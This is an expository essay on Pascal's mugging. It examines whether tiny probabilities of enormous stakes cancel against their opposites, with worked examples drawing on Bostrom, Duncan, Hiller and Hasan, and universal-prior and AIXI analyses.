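# Cancelling or Calculating: How an Ideal Agent Should Treat Tiny Probabilities of Enormous Stakes

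## The choice to be evaluated and the terms it needs

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. For the threat to be real, our world would have to be a computer simulation, the stranger would have to be in touch with an operator outside it, and the operator's machine would need room for a population of any finite size. Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh off the threat, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an artificial agent built to calculate would give the stranger's story some probability above zero, multiply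 it by the number of lives, and get a product that outweighs five dollars and everything else on Earth.

### How a short description can name the number

The carets are a typed form of the up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 for very large integers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the one-arrow operation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. A tower of only four threes is a number with more than three trillion digits.

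Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation. To evaluate 3^^^^3, one would start with 3, build a tower of threes of that height, use the result as the height of the next tower, and continue for 3^^^3 − 1 steps in total. Nobody could finish this calculation. Yudkowsky notes that even writing out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits would take enormously more material than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. Yet the rule is the same at every level, so a program of a few lines can express it using only the number 3, the count of arrows and the instruction to repeat.

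### Expected value and utility

To compare acts under uncertainty, decision theorists list each act's possible outcomes and give each outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. They then calculate the act's expected value, which philosophers often call "expected utility", by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding the results. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected value.

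*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the walker takes it, they stay dry but have to carry it, an outcome with utility 5 whatever the weather. If they leave it, they either get wet, with utility 0, or walk dry and unburdened, with utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better.

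Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no verdict, so we can set the walker's loss of five dollars at 1 unit and measure everything else against it. Utilities need not be selfish, since an agent may care about the lives of strangers and count them. One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's post suggested leaving out the people and having the stranger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility, by the victim's own measure. It then no longer helps to reply that so many distinct people could not exist, or that each further death matters less than the last.

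Replying that no outcome could be that bad does help, because the threat works as stated only on an agent whose utility is unbounded, meaning that there is no finite limit on its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

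### Finite stakes in place of infinite ones

The mugging is named after the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that a person unsure whether God exists should wager that he does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* reconstructs the argument, salvation has infinite utility and everything else at stake is finite. Infinity times any positive probability is infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected value even if the probability that he exists is one in a billion. Some critics of this step reject infinite utilities, and others point to the many other gods who might offer the same reward.

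Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rebuilt the case without any infinity. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for a reward tomorrow. Pascal at first resists, sensibly, by lowering his estimate of the chance of being paid as the promises grow. He thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing a modest sum, and a much smaller chance of seeing 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims magical powers and gets Pascal to commit to a single probability, one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16), that he will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected surplus of nearly 100 days. The mugger specifies that his powers are "strictly finite".

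In the original wager, the probability drops out of the calculation, so two acts with different chances of an infinite reward come out tied. If one also admits a chance of infinite loss, the sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bostrom's version avoids both problems by making the stakes finite. The probability then affects the result, and if Pascal had put it at one in 10 quintillion (10^-19), the same offer would have been a bad deal. The difference between two finite contributions is also always defined, and when the stakes are large enough, a small difference in probability can settle the choice.

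### Where the probabilities come from

An agent's prior probability for a hypothesis is the one it assigns before seeing the evidence, and its posterior probability is the one it assigns afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the walker, whose prior for rain was 0.6, sees dark clouds, which come before 80 per cent of rainy walks and 20 per cent of dry ones. The posterior for rain is then 0.48 divided by 0.56, or about 0.86.

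The rule needs a prior. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, describe a general way to choose one, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s from two old principles. One, which they credit to Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the data, so none of these gets a prior of zero. The other is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis.

Solomonoff's approach measures simplicity by program length. Scholarpedia's overview of algorithmic information theory explains that an object's complexity can be measured by the length of its shortest description. For example, a row of sixty-four digits that alternates 0 and 1 can be described as "01, thirty-two times", but most rows of sixty-four random digits have no description much shorter than the row itself. For a computer, the description is a program, and its length is measured in binary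 digits, or bits.

The universal prior assigns each output the probability that a general-purpose computer, called the reference machine, would produce it if fed the results of fair coin flips as a program. Each extra bit that a program needs halves the chance of hitting on it by luck, so things that short programs can produce get most of the probability, and everything computable gets some. Hutter and colleagues use the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce it directly with a probability of about 10^-30, so a simple rule that prints 1s is a far more likely explanation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses two well-known problems with this prior. It depends on the choice of reference machine, and no agent can compute it, though computable approximations exist.

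Yudkowsky pointed out that for an agent that works this way, the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs or how much memory it uses. A program that computes 3^^^^3 is barely longer than one that computes 3^^^3. If the extra arrow adds eight bits, the prior falls by a factor of 256, while the number of victims grows so much that the old number is negligible beside the new one. The rest of the stranger's story adds much more length, since a program would have to specify the simulation, the operator and the link between them, and Yudkowsky granted that this makes the probability far smaller than one would guess from the few English words. But even if the probability were a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for all practical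 purposes, 3^^^^3.

Call a hypothesis Pascalian when its probability is tiny and its stakes are so large that probability times stakes exceeds all ordinary considerations.

### A model of the choice

In a simple model of the choice, paying the stranger costs c. This loss counts among the ordinary consequences, the part of the expected value that comes from probable, everyday outcomes. The threatened harm has size N, in the same units. With probability p+, the harm happens if the agent refuses but not if the agent pays. With probability p−, the opposite hypothesis is true, and the same harm happens if the agent pays but not if the agent refuses. Both are posterior probabilities, since the agent has already heard the stranger speak.

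Expected value of paying: −c − N × p−

Expected value of refusing: −N × p+

Subtract the second line from the first, and the difference in expected value between paying and refusing is

D = −c + N(p+ − p−)

The agent should pay if D is positive and refuse if D is negative. Possibilities in which the harm happens whatever the agent does, or in which it never happens, add the same amount to both lines and so cancel in the subtraction. When the term N(p+ − p−) is not zero, it is the residual, the amount that remains after the agent has set the Pascalian hypothesis against its opposite.

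Bostrom's dialogue fits the same formula, with a reward in place of an averted harm. In it, c is 1, N is 10^18 and p+ is 10^-16. Pascal never considers that the mugger might reward him for keeping the wallet, so p− is implicitly zero and D = 99.

The number 3^^^^3 is too large for worked arithmetic, so this example uses a much smaller one. Let c be 1, let N be 10^100, and let both probabilities be near 10^-40. Each hypothesis alone then contributes about 10^60 units, compared with 1 unit for the five dollars. The right choice depends on how closely the two contributions match.

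| p+ − p− | As a share of 10^-40 | Residual | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-42 | one part in 100 | 10^58 | about 10^58 | pay |
| 10^-70 | one part in 10^30 | 10^30 | about 10^30 | pay |
| 10^-99 | one part in 10^59 | 10 | 9 | pay |
| 10^-100 | one part in 10^60 | 1 | 0 | indifferent |
| 10^-101 | one part in 10^61 | 0.1 | −0.9 | refuse |
| 0 | none | none | −1 | refuse |
| −10^-42 | one part in 100, reversed | −10^58 | about −10^58 | refuse |

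The ordinary consequences determine the choice only when the two probabilities differ by less than c/N, which here is 10^-100. Since the probabilities are near 10^-40, they would have to agree to one part in 10^60. Two lengths close to the width of the observable universe that agreed this closely would differ by about 10^-33 metres, far less than the width of a proton. The requirement tightens in proportion to the stakes, so if N were 10^200 and the probabilities stayed the same, they would have to agree to one part in 10^160.

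In the last row of the table, the agent refuses to pay, which agrees with common sense, but it refuses only because it believes that paying is slightly more likely than refusing to bring about the harm. It would refuse even if refusing cost it a fortune, so the five dollars don't affect its decision. A commenter had objected that the argument assumed a difference in favour of paying, and Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference causes the same trouble.

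The dispute over how to handle p+ and p− began in the comments under the original post. An early objector saw no reason why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less, and wrote that the two possibilities "would seem to cancel out". Yudkowsky replied by describing an agent that computes each probability without trying to make them match, and asked whether anyone could rely on the results being exactly equal. In exact cancellation, the two contributions sum to zero, so D is −c. In approximate cancellation, the agent treats them as summing to zero because the probabilities look about equal. A gap of one per cent would pass as "about equal" in most settings, but in the model it is worth 10^58 times the five dollars. But an agent with no information favouring either hypothesis may have no grounds for believing in a gap of any particular size or direction. The question is whether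 it may treat p+ and p− as equal or must calculate the difference.

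## Cancelling each hypothesis against its opposite

Philosophers were setting hypotheses against their opposites in reply to Pascal's wager long before Yudkowsky's post. The many-gods objection is that Pascal's reasoning works equally well for any god who offers an infinite reward, so it doesn't support his god over the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could argue the same way. James Cargile showed in 1966 that rival gods are easy to invent, since for every real number x, one can imagine a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else. The rival source of reward could also be something other than a god, such as the machines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* that supply infinite pleasure whatever one believes.

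Adding more religions does not by itself help the non-believer. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Duncan considers a choice that includes a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. Belief in either religion then has infinite expected value, while non-belief still has only finite value. A god who saves everybody would make non-belief infinitely valuable too, but a believer would still be saved in more of the possible cases. To complete the symmetry, Duncan adds a god who saves non-believers and annihilates believers. This god is the opposite hypothesis to Pascal's, with the same stakes and the effect of belief reversed. The non-believer only has to give him a probability above zero. Leslie Stephen had used such a god against Pascal in 1898, and Yudkowsky's post has a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

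### Why infinite stakes hide a difference in probability

If one possible god gives an infinite reward for belief and another gives one for non-belief, both choices have infinite expected value and so tie, however improbable either god is. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that infinities are "featureless and blank", which makes it easy to argue that they cancel. Strictly, the difference between two infinities is undefined, not zero.

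Duncan uses two lottery tickets to show that expected value can fail to separate a better option from a worse one when the prize is infinite. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The ticket called SAFE BET wins if a black marble is drawn, and LONG SHOT wins if the white one is. For a prize of a million dollars, anyone would take SAFE BET. For a prize of infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but SAFE BET is still plainly better. George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the option more likely to yield the infinite prize. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, therefore call the many-gods objection a formal problem for the wager and not a substantive one.

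Duncan prefers to replace infinity with H, an arbitrarily large finite number. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999 × H and LONG SHOT 0.000001 × H, so the calculation again favours the ticket that anyone would choose. Let pc be the probability of the god who saves only Christians, ps the probability of the god who saves only non-believers, and f the worldly advantage of not believing. Christian belief has the higher expected value when

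pc − ps > f/H

The condition for paying the mugger has the same form, because D is positive when p+ − p− exceeds c/N. Duncan gives the example of a pc of 0.00002 and a ps of 0.00001. If H is 10^100, belief then has the higher expected value by about 10^95 units, even though each god is very improbable and their probabilities differ by only one in 100,000. With finite stakes, then, the opposite hypothesis has to be as probable as the original to within f/H, not merely possible, for the two to cancel.

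Defenders of Pascal's wager have offered reasons to think that the opposing hypotheses do not cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jeff Jordan's suggestion that outlandish gods have "no backing of tradition", and an argument by William Lycan and George Schlesinger that an absolutely perfect god is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that the wager survives if there is "any imperfection in the mirror".

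Duncan weighs the imperfections against each other. He treats the New Testament as very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. Against this, he argues that a perfect god would be unlikely to withhold sufficient evidence and then reward people for believing anyway, and that it would be slightly less strange for such a god to reward those who respected the lack of evidence. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001 per cent. He concludes that we cannot tell which god is more probable, not that they are equally probable, and the distinction matters a great deal for an agent that multiplies by H.

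### Typing QWERTYUIOP

The commenter who told Yudkowsky that the two possibilities "would seem to cancel out", whom others in the discussion identify as Tom McCabe, gave another example. It is possible, he wrote, that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP causes death and suffering on a nearly infinite scale, because the overlords who run our simulation have programmed it strangely. He types them anyway, because he has no more reason to think that typing them would cause deaths than that it would save lives.

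An agent would find it hard to do without cancellation altogether. A commenter called Mitchell pointed out that people can mug themselves just by wondering whether 3^^^^3 lives depend on what they do next. An agent could ask this about every act, including scratching its nose and sitting still. Unless most of these possibilities cancel out, the ordinary consequences of an act would hardly ever determine the agent's choice.

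Another commenter gave two reasons for expecting the probabilities to match exactly: the reversed hypothesis has the same complexity as the original, and the same evidence supports it. Bayes' rule shows why these would be enough. Dividing the posterior of the hypothesis by the posterior of its opposite gives

p+/p− = (ratio of their priors) × (ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence)

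If the prior depends only on complexity and the two hypotheses are equally complex, the first ratio is 1. If both hypotheses make the agent's observations equally likely, the second ratio is also 1. Then p+ equals p−, the residual is zero, and D is −c for any N, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. An agent that relies on this argument doesn't need to show that the probabilities are small enough to ignore.

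A hypothesis and its opposite seem equally complex at first sight. Changing "typing these letters kills multitudes" to "typing these letters saves multitudes" swaps the outcomes and leaves the simulation, the overlords and the population unchanged. A commenter asked how any computation could find a difference between the two when it starts with no data about a link between the keys and the lives. Yudkowsky answered that they are still different scenarios, so their computed priors might not match.

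Some who accepted the cancellation argument for QWERTYUIOP rejected it for the mugger. One called the threat "a shred of Bayesian evidence", which the keyboard case lacks. Someone else thought the cancellation might be an artefact of the example, and imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and always kept his word. The keyboard case may not be entirely free of evidence either, since the operator of a simulation might, as another comment suggested, have planted the thought of those letters in the typist's mind.

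### Many muggers in the alley

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, develop the many-gods objection into a full reply to the finite case. They continue Bostrom's dialogue, and their Pascal first tries to make his probabilities small enough to resist the mugger. If he sets a minimum probability for all promises, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it. If he lets the probability fall in proportion to the number of days of bliss on offer, the mugger brings in a boss, who has 2^x other muggers silently make the same promise of x days, and the total expected bliss grows without limit. Pascal can choose probabilities that fall faster still, but only to protect his wallet. He can also refuse to assign any, but then he has to explain why he assigns probabilities to anything else.

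A stranger then raises a possibility that Bostrom's Pascal never considered. If Pascal declines the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, one of the mugger's companions might give him the same number of days precisely because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he can't show that it is any less likely than his own story.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when the agent has taken account of it in its calculation, even if only as one member of a long series to which the agent gave a probability distribution. They argue that the mugger makes remote possibilities salient on one side of the choice but not on the other. An agent may therefore discount a newly salient possibility if it realises that it had overlooked a symmetrical one that would cancel it. To discount a whole series of newly salient possibilities, the agent needs an overlooked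 series whose members it can match with them one to one.

Pascal first makes a simpler claim, that the remote outcomes are equally likely whatever he does. The stranger corrects him with the example of a wallet that grows wings. The wallet is more likely to fly across the mugger's house and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over than if he keeps it. But if he keeps it, it might land in his own sink, and for all anyone can tell, that is as likely as its landing in the mugger's sink if he hands it over. Each act therefore has its own set of remote outcomes. For these to cancel, each outcome in one set must be paired with an outcome in the other that has the same probability and the same value.

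The mugger jokes that his sink is probably bigger. This is a fair objection, because a pair doesn't fully cancel if some detail makes one member slightly more likely. The stranger answers that individual possibilities may differ in some objective sense, but Pascal has no reason to give one set a greater overall expected value than the other. If the totals did differ, the stranger concedes, "then maybe he should take your offer". The defence is therefore conditional. Hiller and Hasan keep classical decision theory intact, so their Pascal must pay if he has reason to believe that the set on the mugger's side is worth more by at least the price of the wallet.

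This view does not treat probabilities differently just because they are small. A car journey emits greenhouse gases, which creates a slight risk of making the world worse. The journey also has a slight chance of making the world better, but the chance of harm is greater, so the two do not cancel. Pascal counts the difference as a reason against frivolous drives. The mugger then divides a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or in ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. He is very unlikely to strike at any particular one of those instants. But at every instant, a blow is less likely if Pascal moves away than if he stays. No symmetrical possibility offsets that difference, so Pascal moves away.

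The view's implications for risks to the distant future are less clear. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who claims no magic powers and instead appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that their argument answers this mugger only to the extent that the risks he cites have symmetrical counterparts. They believe that at least some do, but do not argue for it there. They also hold that a being with vast powers would have little need for Pascal's money. That point concerns the evidence, and it would matter even if no risks could be paired with counterparts.

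### From "no reason to think them unequal" to "equal"

This defence depends heavily on the stranger's phrase "for all we can tell". Having no reason to think two probabilities unequal does not by itself give an agent a reason to think them equal. The principle of indifference would supply that reason. Under this principle, an agent gives each of n possibilities probability 1/n if the evidence gives no reason to favour any of them over the others. Applied to a hypothesis and its opposite, the principle yields exact cancellation.

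But the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The ticket will either win or lose, but nobody should conclude that each outcome has a probability of 1/2. We know how to divide the cases in the lottery because we know there are a million tickets and each is equally likely to be drawn, but we have no such knowledge about the operators of simulations.

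Suppose an agent gives a total probability of 2 × 10^-40 to hypotheses on which 10^100 units of harm depend on the payment. If it divides this probability equally between "refusing brings the harm" and "paying brings the harm", each gets 10^-40. If paying costs 1 unit, D is −1, so the agent refuses. Suppose it instead divides the hypotheses by the operator's motive. The operator might punish refusal because it promised to, punish refusal because it dislikes meanness, or punish payment because it dislikes gullibility. If each motive gets a third of the total, p+ − p− is about 6.7 × 10^-41 and D is about 6.7 × 10^59, so the agent pays, although it has learned nothing new. If it thinks of a second motive for punishing payment and again divides the total equally, the two sides cancel, but a fifth motive of either kind would make them unequal again.

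Nor is it enough that the possibilities on each side never run out. A commenter argued that because the conceivable divine rewards and punishments for every action are infinite in number, they must balance. But an agent can't give infinitely many exclusive possibilities the same positive probability, since the total would exceed 1. It has to give them unequal weights, and then two endless series can have different totals:

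| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that favour paying (× 10^-40) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … | 1 |
| Hypotheses that favour refusing (× 10^-40) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/2 |

Every hypothesis in the upper row has a partner directly below it, with none left over, but if all have the same stakes, the upper row contributes twice as much as the lower row. Matching hypotheses one to one does not show that they cancel unless partners also have equal probabilities and equal stakes. If the stakes grow quickly enough along the series, the total can depend on the order in which the agent adds the pairs.

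Having no evidence is different from having equally strong evidence on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether complete ignorance should count as "sharp indifference", meaning a probability of exactly 1/2. It raises the worry that someone who gives God's existence any probability, even 1/2, may be pretending to have evidence they lack. An agent with equally strong evidence on both sides does have a reason for choosing 1/2. Hilary Greaves has drawn a related distinction, about the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts, between symmetrical evidence and evidence that is merely hard to weigh.

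If p+ and p− are equal, the agent should refuse and keep the five dollars. If the agent can't tell which is greater, D might be enormous in either direction, so the five dollars can't settle the choice. Duncan accepts the corresponding result for the wager, which he calls indeterminate. He argues that non-believers may reject Pascal's conclusion, but not that the worldly advantages of non-belief break the tie. Hiller and Hasan want the stronger result that Pascal should keep his wallet because it has money in it. That result requires equality, which having "no reason to assign a greater value" does not establish.

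### When an agent may pair two hypotheses

A symmetry in what the agent knows justifies equal probabilities better than ignorance does. Suppose someone hides a coin under one of two identical cups while you are out of the room, and you write down all your information, including anything you know about how people choose between cups. If swapping "left" and "right" leaves that description the same, you cannot consistently give the cups different probabilities, because you would be drawing two conclusions from the same information.

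To apply the same check to a Pascalian hypothesis, an agent can swap the two acts wherever they appear in its evidence and background beliefs, and look for any change. The agent must also give the hypothesis and its swapped version the same prior probability, and their stakes must be the same size. Each hypothesis may be used only once, so that none is left over and uncounted. These conditions give the following results for the cases above.

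| Case | What changes when the acts are exchanged | May the agent cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing QWERTYUIOP or not | Nothing the typist has observed | Yes, if the prior is symmetrical too |
| Keeping the winged wallet or handing it over | Details of the two houses, such as the size of the sink | Only if those details make no difference to the totals |
| Driving or staying at home | The emissions belong to driving | No |
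| Standing still or stepping back | The mugger's reach favours stepping back | No |
| Belief or non-belief | Scripture favours one god, Duncan's moral argument the other | No, and the direction of the difference is unclear |
| Paying or refusing the stranger | He said that refusing would bring the deaths | Not before weighing his words |

Near symmetry between two acts is not enough for cancellation. The first worked example required symmetry to one part in 10^60, and hardly any two real acts meet that standard. Even typing ten letters and leaving the keyboard alone are different kinds of act, and a prior that depends on that difference could give their hypotheses slightly different probabilities. The keyboard case is therefore a good argument against worrying about those particular letters, but it proves exact cancellation only for an agent whose prior does not depend on such differences.

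The evidence alone is enough for the stranger's threat to fail the check, because swapping "pay" and "refuse" in the agent's record of the conversation changes what the stranger said. He would be asking for five dollars and threatening to kill 3^^^^3 people if he gets them. His actual words might make p+ larger than p−, make it smaller, or leave both as they were, but to know which, the agent would need an argument about how such people behave.

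## Calculating the difference under a universal prior

Yudkowsky's objection to cancellation starts with the prior probabilities an agent needs for the two hypotheses before it can weigh the stranger's words. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, he doubted that these priors would match if an AI calculated them "without any a priori desire that things should exactly cancel out". He did not claim to know which would be larger. In the post, he had worried that people look for reasons to dismiss the mugging because they dislike its conclusion. A mind that strictly followed Solomonoff's method would have no such motive, and if the difference is not zero, "it will just compute it".

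A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Andrew objected that anyone who can imagine a number as large as 3^^^^3 can also imagine a probability as small as 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered that the agent has to calculate the probability rather than choose it, and that the stranger's story has a far higher probability than that under the universal prior. Andrew also complained that the stakes came from "transcribing what some dude says to you". Yudkowsky replied that the agent attaches utilities to descriptions of possible universes, whoever mentions them. On this view, the agent's calculation already includes both the hypothesis and its opposite before the stranger speaks.

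### The prior as a sum over programs

The universal prior of a hypothesis h is

P(h) = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that produce h, where L is the program's length in bits

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways coin flips could make the reference machine produce h. Adding useless digits to the end of a program should not count as a new way, so *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* leaves out any program whose beginning already produces h. A hypothesis gains probability from having short programs and from having many of them.

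A commenter asked how a calculation could find a difference with no data about the keys and the lives. One answer is that the formula uses program lengths to assign each hypothesis a prior probability before any data arrive, and two different hypotheses need not get the same one.

Solomonoff's original method predicts a sequence that the predictor can't influence. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended it to an agent that acts. Each program takes the agent's acts as input and returns what the agent will observe, including a reward. The agent, which later papers call AIXI, weights these programs by the universal prior and chooses the act with the highest expected total reward. In the mugging, programs in which the harm occurs only if the agent refuses count towards p+, and programs in which it occurs only if the agent pays count towards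 p−.

### When the reversal costs one bit

Suppose that each hypothesis gets nearly all its probability from a single program, and that the stranger's words favour neither hypothesis. Suppose also that the reference machine has an instruction meaning "if the agent refuses, do the following", and that reversing the condition takes one extra bit. The program for the opposite hypothesis is then one bit longer, so p− is about half of p+.

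With the standard numbers (c = 1, N = 10^100 and p+ = 10^-40):

p− = 5 × 10^-41

p+ − p− = 5 × 10^-41

Residual = 10^100 × 5 × 10^-41 = 5 × 10^59

The agent should pay, by an enormous margin. A probability of 10^-40 corresponds to a program of about 133 bits, so this result comes entirely from the difference between 133 bits and 134. The difference in probability is half of p+, which is tiny beside everyday probabilities, as Yudkowsky's phrase "tiny differentials" suggests, but still far too large for the five dollars to matter.

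The commenter who held that the two hypotheses are equally complex could reply that reversing the condition need not make the program longer. On another machine, every conditional instruction might contain one bit that is 0 for "if the agent refuses" and 1 for "if the agent pays". The two shortest programs would then have the same length. Similar hypotheses often tie in this way because program lengths are whole numbers. If only the shortest program counted, each tie would give exact cancellation.

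The full sum also includes all the longer programs, so a tie between the shortest programs does not make the sums equal. Suppose one hypothesis has programs of 10, 12 and 13 bits and its opposite has programs of 10, 12 and 14 bits. The shortest programs tie, but the sums are 22/16,384 and 21/16,384, which differ by about 5 per cent. For the sums to be equal, the programs on the two sides would have to balance over all lengths together.

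A long program can still decide the choice. A program of L bits with no counterpart on the other side adds N × 2^(−L) to the residual. This amount exceeds c whenever L is less than the base-2 logarithm of N/c. For the standard numbers, that logarithm is about 332, so a single unbalanced program of 332 bits is enough to outweigh the five dollars. There are nearly 10^100 strings of that length to check. For 3^^^^3, the limit on L is too large to write out, so any unbalanced program that anyone could write would be short enough to outweigh c.

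Whether the two hypotheses cancel can depend on which standard definition of the universal prior the agent uses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two for AIXI. One weights each environment by its shortest program alone, and the other sums over all programs. Leike and Hutter describe the two as "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". For most theoretical purposes, it is enough that universal priors stay within a constant factor of each other. Here, though, a factor of 1.05 makes a difference worth more than 10^58 times the five dollars.

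### Machines on which the calculation gives zero

The exact difference can still be zero if swapping the two hypotheses changes neither the prior nor the evidence. For the universal prior, this requires a reversible way to convert every program for one hypothesis into a program for the other without changing its length or the probability it gives to the agent's observations. Every term in p+ then has an equal term in p−. Without this symmetry, the totals could be equal only by coincidence, for example if the evidence favoured one hypothesis by exactly the factor by which the prior favoured the other.

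In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) show how to build one such symmetry into a prior. They allow rewards to range from −1 to 1, and define the dual of an environment as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. They then modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program must begin with one of two one-bit keywords, POS or NEG. The rest of the program runs as before after POS, and with all rewards reversed after NEG. Each program therefore has a partner of the same length that produces the dual environment, so every environment is exactly as complex as its dual.

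They prove that on such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards gets an average score of exactly zero across all environments, weighted by the prior. The proof does not require knowing the complexity of any environment. So an agent with a universal prior can calculate correctly and find that the contributions cancel.

But this result applies to an agent that has not yet observed anything. Suppose the agent remembers receiving a reward of 0.5 yesterday, and consider a program that fits this memory and predicts a huge punishment if the agent refuses to pay. The program's dual predicts a huge reward for refusing, but it also implies that yesterday's reward was −0.5, which contradicts the agent's memory. To cancel the threat, the agent needs a program that gives the same past rewards but the opposite future ones, and the keywords don't make that program equally short. Any agent facing a mugger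 has already made observations, so this symmetry doesn't protect it.

People could also disagree about whether a symmetrical machine meets Yudkowsky's condition that the agent should have no prior desire for cancellation. Alexander and Hutter think that their keywords remove a bias. They argue that using positive numbers for rewards is only a convention, and that a "pessimistic parallel universe" could just as validly use the opposite convention. One could reply that a designer who picks a machine because the contributions cancel on it has only moved the desire from the agent to the design. Both descriptions seem fair, and in either case the zero comes from a choice that someone made before the agent began to calculate.

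A prior can also be too symmetric to guide an agent's choices. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that has two possible acts at each step and cares only about its first m steps. Every program on their machine begins with m extra bits, one per step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine switches the agent's act for the other one before passing it on. Half of the possible strings of extra bits switch the act at any given step, so both acts lead to the same expected results. Experience doesn't help the agent choose, because each step's bit is independent of the earlier ones.

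The residual is then zero, but so is D, which should be −c. An agent with this prior has no reason to keep its five dollars or to step out of the way of a car. To cancel the Pascalian hypotheses while keeping the ordinary consequences, a designer would need a symmetry that applies only to the Pascalian hypotheses, and the universal prior does not specify which those are.

### How the reference machine can reverse the sign

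Most reference machines have no such symmetry, and program lengths differ from one machine to another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a fixed number k such that every program for B has an equivalent for A that is at most k bits longer. Here k is the length of a translator that lets A run programs written for B. The same translator can be put in front of any program for B, so k doesn't depend on the program. So when an agent switches from B to A, no hypothesis's probability falls by more than a factor of 2^k.

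For many purposes this is reassuring. Leike and Hutter point out that when the universal prior is used to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine alters the limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant. For the sign of a difference, the theorem is much less helpful. Suppose that on machine A, it takes one extra bit to say "if the agent pays", while on machine B it takes one extra bit to say "if the agent refuses":

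| Machine | p+ | p− | Residual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-40 | 5 × 10^-41 | 5 × 10^59 | pay |
| B | 5 × 10^-41 | 10^-40 | −5 × 10^59 | refuse |

Each hypothesis's description length differs by one bit between the machines, which the invariance theorem permits for any k of 1 or more, yet the resulting priors favor opposite choices equally strongly.

The theorem guarantees that the sign stays the same across machines when one hypothesis is far more probable than the other. If the translators are k bits long in one direction and j bits long in the other, the ratio of p+ to p− can change by a factor of at most 2^(k+j). With two 10-bit translators, a ratio above about a million on one machine guarantees the same sign on the other, but with two 1,000-bit translators the ratio would have to exceed 2^2000, or about 10^602. A hypothesis and its opposite are alike in almost every detail,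 so their ratio is probably far too close to 1 for the theorem to guarantee the sign.

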